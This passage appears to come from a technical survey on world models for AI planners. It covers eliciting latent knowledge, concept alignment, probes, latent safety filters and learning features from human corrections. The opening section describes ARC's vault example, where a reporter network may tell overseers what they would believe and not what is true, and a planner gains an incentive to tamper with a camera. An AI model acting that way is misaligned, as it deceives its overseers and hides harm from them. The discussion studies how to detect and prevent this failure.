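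Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor would normally have to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second network, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

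The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score. The direct translator computes the answer $g(z)$ from what the predictor's internal state $z$ represents about the room. The human simulator computes $h(v, a)$, what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video $v$ and the actions $a$. People are always right in the training cases, so $g(z) = h(v, a)$ there. But if a thief takes the diamond in a way that no person could detect, and the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers that it is gone while the human simulator answers that it is there. A planner that relies on the human simulator would still have an incentive to tamper with the camera.

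The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues call a simplified version of this task ontology identification. In this version, the AI reasons with an explicit network of variables and probabilities, and the problem is to match its variables with those in a person's network. They find it useful to imagine an AI that represents only atoms while people think about solid objects, but they don't expect so neat a mismatch. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones and may have no short explanation.

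Christiano and colleagues work by proposing a training method and then looking for any plausible case in which it would produce the human simulator. These are some of the methods they considered:

| Proposal | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| Let one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the true answers | The reporter could simulate an exceptionally careful person, who would see through every trick that a human operator could invent |
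| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding of the world | Ordinary training may find useful patterns far more cheaply than people can learn to understand them |
| Have people adopt whichever model predicts the videos best | The best model may have no variable for "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking | That model has a fixed size, while a translator may have to grow with the predictor |
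| Penalise reporters that use a lot of computation | The training cases may be easy enough for a human simulator to answer cheaply |
| Penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the prediction, such as the finished video | What people will believe may become clear before what really happens |

The last and least obvious of these failures could arise if a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will take the diamond later only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could therefore do better by reporting what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is safe.

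Such a counterexample shows that a method can fail but doesn't show how often it would. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and think it plausible that future systems will use mostly familiar concepts. They look for methods that work even in the worst case because a method that depends on people outsmarting the AI might suddenly stop working as AI improves. They think the penalty on computation is more promising than the other methods in the table, because a direct translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already made. They also suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. If it reports tampering where the signs are obvious but not in a nearly identical case where they are hidden, it may be simulating human beliefs.

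The programme depends on the predictor having the information. That is a reasonable assumption for a rigged camera, which changes what the video shows. It is less secure if the thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica. Both stones would produce the same video, so a predictor trained on video could fail to distinguish them, much as a robot's map can fail to distinguish a vase from a box. The owner would have lost the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the reporter, because they ask it only for information the predictor has.

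They hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page published a few years later by the AI research group EleutherAI, states that there are still no surefire ways to understand what trained systems believe, and that the most common approach is some version of asking them. If a language-model planner answers that the vase is safe, it might be reporting its own prediction, or it might only be writing what a person would be likely to write. The vault example has the same ambiguity. Probes, which a later section covers, read internal states directly, but somebody has to train them on cases with known answers. Another way to address the mismatch is to teach people the system's categories, as in the experiment where grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

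### How people simplify a task

People's own categories are less fixed than the vault example suggests. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people plan with only part of what they can see. Participants moved a dot to a goal through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had seven blue obstacles and a fixed set of walls.

Their model of an ideal planner with limited attention scores each possible simplification. If $c$ is the set of obstacles a person takes into account, and $\pi_c$ is the plan they would make if no others existed, then the value of the simplification is

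$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $U(\pi_c)$ is the plan's score in the real maze, where each step subtracts 1, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the set. An obstacle is therefore worth including only if doing so saves more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Obstacles that the model predicted people would include generally got higher ratings. The result held for 162 other people who could see the obstacles only until they started to move, and so had to plan in advance. A third experiment, with 156 people, used mazes in which some obstacles were important to the plan but far from the best route. Half of the participants then said which of two places had contained an obstacle. The model predicted how accurate they were and how confident they felt.

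People might remember some obstacles better simply because they had looked at them or moved past them. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 88 new participants look at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and 80 others follow a trail of crumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped predict what the original participants remembered after controlling for both groups' answers. On all nine measures, it was the most or second most useful of eleven predictors, which included distance from the route and several other theories of planning.

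Memory is indirect evidence about planning, but another version of the experiment reduced this problem by hiding each obstacle until participants moved the mouse over it. The model also predicted which obstacles they revealed and for how long. These puzzles are small and have a clear goal, and people may simplify differently when the stakes are higher. Still, participants left out obstacles that were in plain view, and which ones they left out varied from maze to maze. A person's plan can therefore omit something they can see, can name and may care about.

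### Reading goals from simplified plans

This creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does. The standard version assumes that the person plans with an accurate model of how actions work, apart from some random error. If $\zeta$ is the observed behaviour and $R$ a possible reward function, it calculates

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)$$

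Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, add the person's simplified model of the task, $\tilde{T}$, as a second unknown:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Suppose the robot sees the resident walk close to the vase, over the loose floorboard. The robot starts with a 90% belief that the resident cares about the vase and a 20% belief that the resident knows about the board. A resident who cares about the vase and knows about the board would take that path 5% of the time, and any other resident would take it 95% of the time. If the robot assumes that the resident knows about the board, its belief that the resident cares about the vase falls to 32%. If it keeps its 20% belief that the resident knows, it falls only to 88%.

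Rane and colleagues illustrate the error with Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't realise the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the way concludes that she prefers fast food.

They simulated this in three grids with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Some walkers used openings in the obstacles, and others treated each obstacle as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred the pink goal but ignored the openings, so it could reach pink in only one grid and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

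When 100 people watched the same routes, 70% gave the right answer in the hard case, and 98% or 99% did in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one. Those correlations appear to rest on only four scenarios, so the confident mistake in the hard case is more informative. The instructions had told participants that walkers might not notice the openings. The study therefore shows that people can allow for someone else's simplification when they know it is possible, but not how often they think of it unprompted.

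Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse the standard method can do. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, the greatest difference between the real task and the person's version of it, and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. That last term is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can matter a lot over a long task, though it need not.

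Joint inference also has a weakness: if ignorance can explain behaviour, almost any behaviour can be reconciled with almost any preference. In a grid where the pink goal looks unreachable, a walker who prefers yellow behaves just like one who prefers pink but has missed the opening. The joint method got the hard case right only because one of the three grids let the walker reach both goals. A robot in the flat would likewise need to see the resident in varied situations, or ask what the resident prefers.

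The approach partly resolves Wentworth's dilemma. A robot can predict with its own, better model and use a separate model of the resident's simplifications to interpret what the resident does, so it doesn't have to adopt the resident's mistakes. But Rane and colleagues could easily write down the walker's model because it was the true grid with the openings filled in. They acknowledge that real settings have far more features. If a planner's variables are as unfamiliar as those in the vault example, nobody can describe the person's model just by deleting parts of the planner's.

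### Whether there is one human ontology to match

All of these proposals need a set of human categories for the translation to match, and some people would deny that a single, stable set exists. Principals disagree about categories. The delivery firm may count a vase as damaged only if it can't hold water, while the resident counts any crack as damage. One person's categories also vary with the task, as the maze experiments suggest, and change over time. If the resident wants to protect "the antique vase" and learns that it is a modern reproduction, they may discover only then whether they cared about its age or about that particular object. De Blanc notes that people go through ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values.

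This is a good argument against looking for a single correct translation, but some translations are still better than others. The firm and the resident may disagree about cracks, but they agree that a vase in forty pieces is broken. Christiano and colleagues similarly limit their aim to correct answers to straightforward questions, such as whether a thief has taken the diamond. They set aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years. After an ordinary theft, a report that the diamond was still there would be wrong in any ontology.

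A disagreement about a borderline case may also make no difference to the plan. Suppose each step counts as a loss of 1. The short route takes 4 steps and might give the vase a hairline crack, and the long route takes 6 and is safe. The resident counts a crack as a loss of 20, and the firm counts it as no loss. If the chance of a crack is 5%, the short route is worth $-5$ to the resident and $-4$ to the firm, so both prefer it to the long route at $-6$. If the chance is 30%, the short route is worth $-10$ to the resident, who now prefers the long route, while the firm still prefers the short one. They disagree about the route only when the chance is above 10%, so the robot doesn't need a ruling on whether a crack counts when the chance is lower.

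A planner could therefore keep several translations, act when the same plan ranks best under all of them, and otherwise refer the decision to its principals. This only works if its model represents cracks and one of the translations is the resident's. The method also doesn't settle whose ruling should prevail, which depends on the procedures for handling disagreement described in a later section.

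## Testing whether a world model encodes safety-relevant variables

A robot can apply the resident's definition of "broken" only if its world model represents cracks. A good delivery record doesn't show that it does, so an auditor has to follow the variable from the sensors to the plan and test each stage:

| Check | Question in the flat | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and variable | What counts as breakage, and what does it depend on? | Written definitions and labelled recordings |
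| Sensors | Do the readings differ when the floorboard is loose? | A classifier trained on the readings |
| Latent state | Does the latent state differ too? | Probes, and pairs of scenes that differ in one respect |
| Predictions | Does the model predict that the vase will fall if the robot crosses the board? | Predicted outcomes compared with real ones |
| Plan | Does the route change if the auditor edits the variable inside the model? | Causal interventions |

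Wang and colleagues also trace errors through two later stages, in which the robot carries out the action and then learns from the result.

### Naming the harm and the variable

An auditor has to label each recording as safe or unsafe, and a rule like "don't damage anything" is too vague for that. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied a robot arm that heated wax and poured rice. They counted the wax as overheated above 72°C, detected as an average brightness above 0.75 in an infrared image. They counted more than five visible grains of rice as a spill. A model that passed an audit with this spill threshold could fail one with a stricter threshold, such as a single grain.

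The harm may also depend on a variable that does not resemble the harm itself. For example, a model might recognise a broken vase in every image but contain no information about the loose board that makes the vase fall, and an auditor who tested only for broken vases would pass it.

### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to test whether a variable can be read from them. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the latent state $z$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

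$$P(\text{vase} \mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

The auditor collects latent states from corridors with and without a vase, fits the probe's weights $w$ and $b$ on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. The world model stays unchanged.

Accuracy can overstate how well a probe works when one outcome is much more common than the other. If one corridor in ten contains a vase, a probe that always predicts "no vase" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on corridors with and without a vase, is only 50%.

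A probe can also score well by memorising answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They call this second task a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

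| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the same network did almost as well on labels unrelated to grammar.

An auditor of the delivery robot could give each flat a random label and test whether the probe can learn the labels. If it can, the probe may be identifying flats by their wallpaper and memorising which ones contain vases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also uses a control to test for a specific shortcut. Its probes predicted whether an internal state copied from a language model's reasoning would help to solve a task. States from early in the reasoning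 succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

Low selectivity is a warning, but it doesn't prove that a probe has failed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. If the internal states record which word they came from, a probe can easily read the random labels from them too. The paper's method got 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the other tests suggested the opposite.

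Small probes, conversely, can miss variables that the model encodes. Suppose a model stores the vase's condition in two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the vase is intact when they match. A linear probe can't classify all four combinations correctly, but a small neural network can. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports results from both linear and non-linear probes for this reason. A negative result from both is more convincing than one from either alone, though the variable could still be stored in a form that neither can read.

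### An information score

Kim and colleagues wanted a measure that accuracy couldn't flatter. Let $Y$ be the safety label and $X$ the observation. Their score is the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that $X$ removes, measured by entropy $H$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

The numerator is the mutual information. The score is 0 if the observation provides no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines it.

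Suppose again that one corridor in ten contains a vase, so $H(Y)$ is 0.469 bits. One probe gives every corridor a 10% chance of containing a vase. Another gives a 50% chance to a fifth of the corridors, half of which do contain one, and 0% to the rest. When their probabilities are converted to yes-or-no answers, both probes are 90% accurate. But the first probe removes no uncertainty and scores 0, while the second leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty and scores 0.57.

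Nobody can calculate $H(Y \mid X)$ exactly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of the world model's encoder and used the probe's average cross-entropy as an estimate. A poor probe makes $H(Y \mid X)$ look larger than it is, so the score estimates a lower bound on how much the images reveal about the variable. A low score can mean that the camera doesn't show the variable, that the encoder dropped it, or that a linear probe couldn't read it.

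In the wax task, the probes scored 0.221 for the ordinary camera and 0.801 for the infrared camera. Their accuracies were 0.870 and 0.969, so someone who looked only at accuracy might have judged the ordinary camera nearly as good. Balanced accuracy would also have shown the gap, at 0.626 against 0.983.

### Heating wax

Kim and colleagues studied a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. They trained Dreamer world models on 180 recordings of a person steering the arm up and down, then built a latent safety filter on each model.

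A latent safety filter checks actions using the world model's latent state. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe the usual parts. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a positive number if the latent state $z$ is safe and a negative one if it is a failure. A value function estimates how close the system will come to failure if the robot does its best from now on. Leaving out discounting, it satisfies

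$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the model predicts after action $a$. A negative value means that, according to the model, failure can no longer be avoided. The filter allows the task's chosen action while the value stays high enough, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest $V(z')$. Agrawal and colleagues also let a user name a new failure at run time by supplying a picture of it. The filter then avoids latent states that resemble the picture's, which can work only if the latent state records what makes the picture bad.

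In the wax task, the robot's default was to leave the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to step in every time. Each filter had 20 trials:

| World model | Information score | F1 for predicted outcomes | Pan lifted | Brightness when filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 0.899 | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Ordinary and infrared cameras | 0.853 | 0.986 | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
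| Ordinary camera, infrared used in training | 0.15 | 0.943 | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The F1 figures come from a test in which each model received three steps of a recording and the actions that followed, then predicted 16 steps ahead without further images. False alarms and missed failures both lower F1, and a perfect score is 1.

The camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials, apparently because its model gave too many false alarms. That model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one recording where the arm lifted the pan, the camera-only model predicted that lifting would overheat the wax. If a model predicts that lifting the pan is no safer than leaving it, the filter has no basis for lifting it. Both models missed about a fifth of the real overheatings, so they differed almost entirely in false alarms.

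The table's last row shows the remedy, a model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well during training. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in every trial, although the information score stayed as low as before, at 0.15. A company could therefore use an infrared camera in the laboratory and sell robots without one.

An auditor who relied on the score would have rejected a filter that worked. The score measures whether an image shows that the wax is too hot now. The filter only has to rank lifting the pan as safer than waiting, and a model can learn that even if it can't read the temperature. Similarly, a robot that can't detect loose boards could still learn that the long route is safer and take it every time.

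Temperature matters for when the filter should intervene. The filter with both cameras intervened just below the failure level of 0.75, while the one with infrared training intervened earlier and much less consistently. The low score was therefore a fair warning about the filter's timing, but not about which action it would take. The trials also didn't penalise early action, so a filter that always lifted the pan immediately would have scored 100% too. Kim and colleagues couldn't determine whether the infrared training improved the latent state itself or only the predictions made from it.

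In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot circle and must leave before it overheats. Ordinary images don't show that the vehicle has burned until it leaves the circle. The filter with infrared images drove the vehicle out in time. The filter with only ordinary images stopped it inside the circle, where it overheated but never looked burnt. This second filter failed completely in use even though its model did well on recorded data, with an F1 of 0.927 for predicted outcomes.

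### Pouring rice

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. A touch sensor on the arm's finger supplied some of the missing information.

The information scores were misleading in the opposite direction. The camera scored 0.962 and the touch sensor only 0.221, because the label recorded whether rice had already spilled. Yet in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the actions that caused one. The model with camera and touch made this error for only one such action. The auditor would have needed to test for a full bottle as well as a spill.

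The problem was also hard to see in the average prediction scores, because the two models had nearly equal F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991. But when their predictions disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times in four. Comparing two models on the cases where they disagree is an easy way to find such a difference.

*Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that tests on recorded data can also miss cases where a model attributes an outcome to the wrong variable, such as the robot's speed instead of the loose board. An auditor can look for this error by running the model twice from the same state with different actions, then comparing the difference between its predictions with what happens in a real trial.

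For the rice task, Kim and colleagues used a simpler filter. It predicts the result of the next few movements and switches to a fallback if the highest predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses known failures to limit how often the filter accepts a new failure.

The researchers calibrated the filter on the 50 spills from the earlier trials. For each spill, they recorded the highest spill probability that the model had predicted for the action responsible. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of actions that cause spills, so they set the threshold at the sixth lowest of the 50 probabilities. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, its predicted probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most $6/51$, or 11.8%. The threshold was 0.02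 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

After calibration, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other one by making it refuse most pours, but it couldn't help the filter tell a full bottle from an empty one.

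### How much a latent state forces a filter to refuse

The refusals in the rice task came partly from the latent state and partly from the classifier that read it. Mootz and colleagues tried to measure the latent state's contribution separately, using the maze described earlier, in which any filter gives merged scenes the same decision. Their new measure needs only logged actions that someone has labelled as safe or hazardous, whereas the safety margin from their work on *Latent Safety Filters* requires the true state of the system.

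Two logged images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues sort similar latent states and actions into cells. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards. The overlap is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one hazard:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 100 safe drives, divided among three cells of 40, 50 and 10. The first cell has no breakages, the second has one and the third has eight. The overlap is $(50+10)/100 = 0.6$.

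They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including all the safe actions in that cell. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum. In the example, the robot has to give up 60 safe drives to prevent nine breakages.

The result depends on the size of the cells. If each cell contained a single drive, the overlap would be zero even for an encoder that didn't represent the vase. The measure is therefore mainly useful for comparing encoders with equally fine cells. It can also be too strict, since one breakage in the example made 50 safe drives count against the encoder. A trained classifier can sometimes separate safe actions from hazards within a cell.

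### Three designs for a safety filter

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three filters. A planner steered a ball through the maze, which contained one randomly placed block. The encoders received two camera images and the ball's position and speed. An action was a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

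In one design, a classifier reads the planner's own latent state, which the world model learned without safety labels. In a second, the labels also help train the world model, so its latent state has to support safety predictions. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. The planner uses the original world model in all three designs, so only the filter differs.

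Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards:

| What the filter reads | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 0.96–0.97 | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Latent state trained with labels | 0.94–0.96 | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

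The 600 scene pairs described earlier differ only in where the block is. They test a latent state well because they barely depend on a probe. Moving the block changed the planner's latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs. The change was about 1% of that distance in the latent state trained with labels and 88% in the separate encoder's. The planner's latent state contained 192 numbers and the separate encoder's only 20, so limited capacity doesn't explain the difference. Training rewarded the world model for recovering the robot's actions, as in Toso and colleagues' method, and the block's position seldom helps with that.

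The planner's filter met its 2% limit on average but still accepted 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. The average stayed low because the filter could detect most wall hazards from the ball's position and speed. For example, if a tenth of hazards involved the block, a filter could accept 15% of those and 0.5% of the others and still average just under 2%. An auditor can catch this kind of failure by measuring each kind of hazard separately. Calibrating on block hazards alone would restore the 2% limit for them, but the filter would probably then reject far more safe actions, because it couldn't detect which ones were near the block.

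Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The first three columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach its goal, and the last two cover all 150:

| Filter | Braked at least once | Stopped short | Reached goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state from the simulator | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
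| Planner's latent state | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained with labels | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder prevented most collisions and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. But collisions still occurred in 7% of episodes, compared with 4% and 1% for the other two designs. Someone who cared much more about avoiding collisions than about making deliveries might prefer the filter that stopped short two-thirds of the time.

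These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, and the first two latent states each came from a single training run. The refusal rates also depend on how easily a small classifier can use the information in a state. A classifier given the true state, including the block's exact position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier on the separate encoder. The calibration used random actions, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the actions that a planner proposes.

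### Whether the planner uses what it represents

A variable can pass every check so far and still have no effect on the plan. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes read grammatical properties from language networks about equally well whether or not the networks' task required those properties. To find out whether a planner uses a variable, an auditor has to change the variable inside the model and see whether the plan changes.

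Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this with a network trained on a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes to predict the network's future moves from its internal state $h$. They then made the smallest change to $h$ that would raise a probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h)$$

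Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If the network uses the information the probe detects, the edit should change the network's next moves accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
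| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The second and third probes were fairly accurate, but editing what they read rarely affected the game. The box directions seem to be the network's actual plan. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any worked, because the network did not follow some edits that would have left a box stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar edits that made an agent form and carry out worse plans in hand-made levels.

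An edit that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because it may be too weak or other parts of the internal state may still contain the old information. For example, the planner in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) received a separate code for external objects. Swapping these codes between episodes left the success rate at exactly 82.40%, and replacing them with zeros gave 81.47%, a difference that could be chance. But the planner also received the original observation, so it could still have used the information about external objects in it.

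For a planner with a separate world model, the auditor can also check how an edit changes the model's predictions. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) does this by editing the velocity of one of two moving objects in the model's hidden state, then letting the model run without new observations. In the flat, the auditor could change "firm board" to "loose board" and check first that the model predicts a fall, then whether the route changes. If the prediction changes but the route doesn't, the fault is in the objective or the search.

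Objectives can fail in this way even in simple tasks. Many planners of the kind described in the introduction choose the plan whose predicted latent state is nearest to the goal's. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examined one in a simulated two-room world. A linear probe explained 99.2% of the variation in the agent's position. But the distance between latent states stopped growing once two positions were about 80 units apart, and shrank beyond about 120. The planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from the goal, and it reached only 26% of distant goals. When Singh replaced the distance with an estimate of the number of steps between states, and retrained nothing else, success rose to 98%.

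That result comes from only one environment, and with another set of weights the same repair reached only 34%, while a simpler repair based on the probe reached 70%. Larger tests support the same conclusion, though. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a world model on a pushing task. Their probe scores differed by at most 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. In the two-room world, LeWorldModel also matched or beat a competing model on every probe but still planned worse.

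Wang, Zuo and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to draw 64 candidate plans, rank them by the planner's own score, carry them out in a simulator and rank them again by the actual result. An auditor could use the same test for breakages, as long as the actual result includes them.

### Variables that nobody thought to test

All these methods start from a list of variables that someone already thought to check. Mootz and colleagues knew about the block because they had put it there, and Kim and colleagues knew that the bottle might be full. A probe that checks whether the robot's model represents the vase can't reveal that the model also fails to represent the cat.

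Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, reduce the dependence on a list. They train a probe on a broad yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names something, but give it 32 unlabelled classes to sort the positive cases into. The probe combines them into one answer:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}\Big)$$

The probe's classes aren't defined in advance, so the way it fills them reflects distinctions that are prominent in the model. Using the internal states of the language model ELMo, the probe separated people from other named things, while with those of BERT, another language model, it grouped people with countries and nationalities. For both models, it grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "first" and "second", and kept larger numbers separate.

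An auditor could train such a probe on whether a delivery led to a complaint and then inspect the classes. One class might contain broken vases and another scratched floors, even if the auditor had listed neither. But the method can only find categories among harms that somebody reported, so it would miss the cat shut in the bedroom unless the resident had complained.

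## Repairing omissions and deciding who chooses the categories

If the resident complains about the cat or pushes the robot away from the vase, the engineers know that something is wrong, but they may not know which variable the robot lacks. Extra sensors and separate safety encoders help only once somebody has identified that variable. Researchers have therefore built robots that learn the missing variable from the person who noticed the problem.

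### Learning a feature from a correction

Many of these robots score a state by adding up weighted features, which are numbers calculated from the state, such as the distance from a table:

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i f_i(s)$$

When a person pushed such a robot off its path, earlier methods adjusted the weights $\theta_i$. No weights will help if no feature covers what the person cares about. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) designed a method for this case in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*.

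The robot first checks whether its features can explain the push. It assumes people choose a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$, where a high $\beta$ means their choices follow the reward closely. Suppose the delivery robot's only feature is the number of steps, and the resident pushes it from the 4-step route onto the 6-step one. If there are no other routes, the probability of that choice is $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, which is 2% when $\beta$ is 2 and 50% when $\beta$ is 0. The push is therefore evidence that $\beta$ is low. If its estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature, though an accidental shove could also trigger this request.

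The robot doesn't ask for demonstrations of the whole task, because these mix several considerations together. Instead, the person gives "feature traces". To teach an arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions. A neural network learns a feature $f$ that should fall along each trace, using the probability that an earlier state $s$ has a higher value than a later one $s'$:

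$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{f(s)}}{e^{f(s)} + e^{f(s')}}$$

A trace of 39 states, the average in one experiment, contains 741 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, uses the original push to adjust the weight, and plans again.

In three tasks with a real robot arm, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, although the demonstrations contained more data. When twelve people taught features to a simulated arm, rewards built from their features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations. However, all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that haven't received a correction.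 A person first teaches each feature separately, then teaches the robot how to combine them.

This repairs the objective more than the world model. The network calculated the laptop feature from a state that already contained the laptop's position. If the delivery robot's state contains only its own position, the resident can teach it to avoid the spot in the hall where the vase stands, but it will keep avoiding that spot after somebody moves the vase.

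### Choosing features with language

People can often name a feature more easily than they can demonstrate it. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn an instruction into an abstraction. If the instruction is "bring me a fruit", a program lists the objects in the camera image, GPT-4 selects the relevant ones, and the program blanks out the rest. The robot then learns from demonstrations using only the masked image. It imitates the demonstrations without planning, but a planner could use the same kind of abstraction.

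In simulated tasks with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, robots trained this way on 10 to 50 demonstrations succeeded more often than robots that learned from whole images. Eighteen people spent much less time editing GPT-4's list of relevant features than writing their own.

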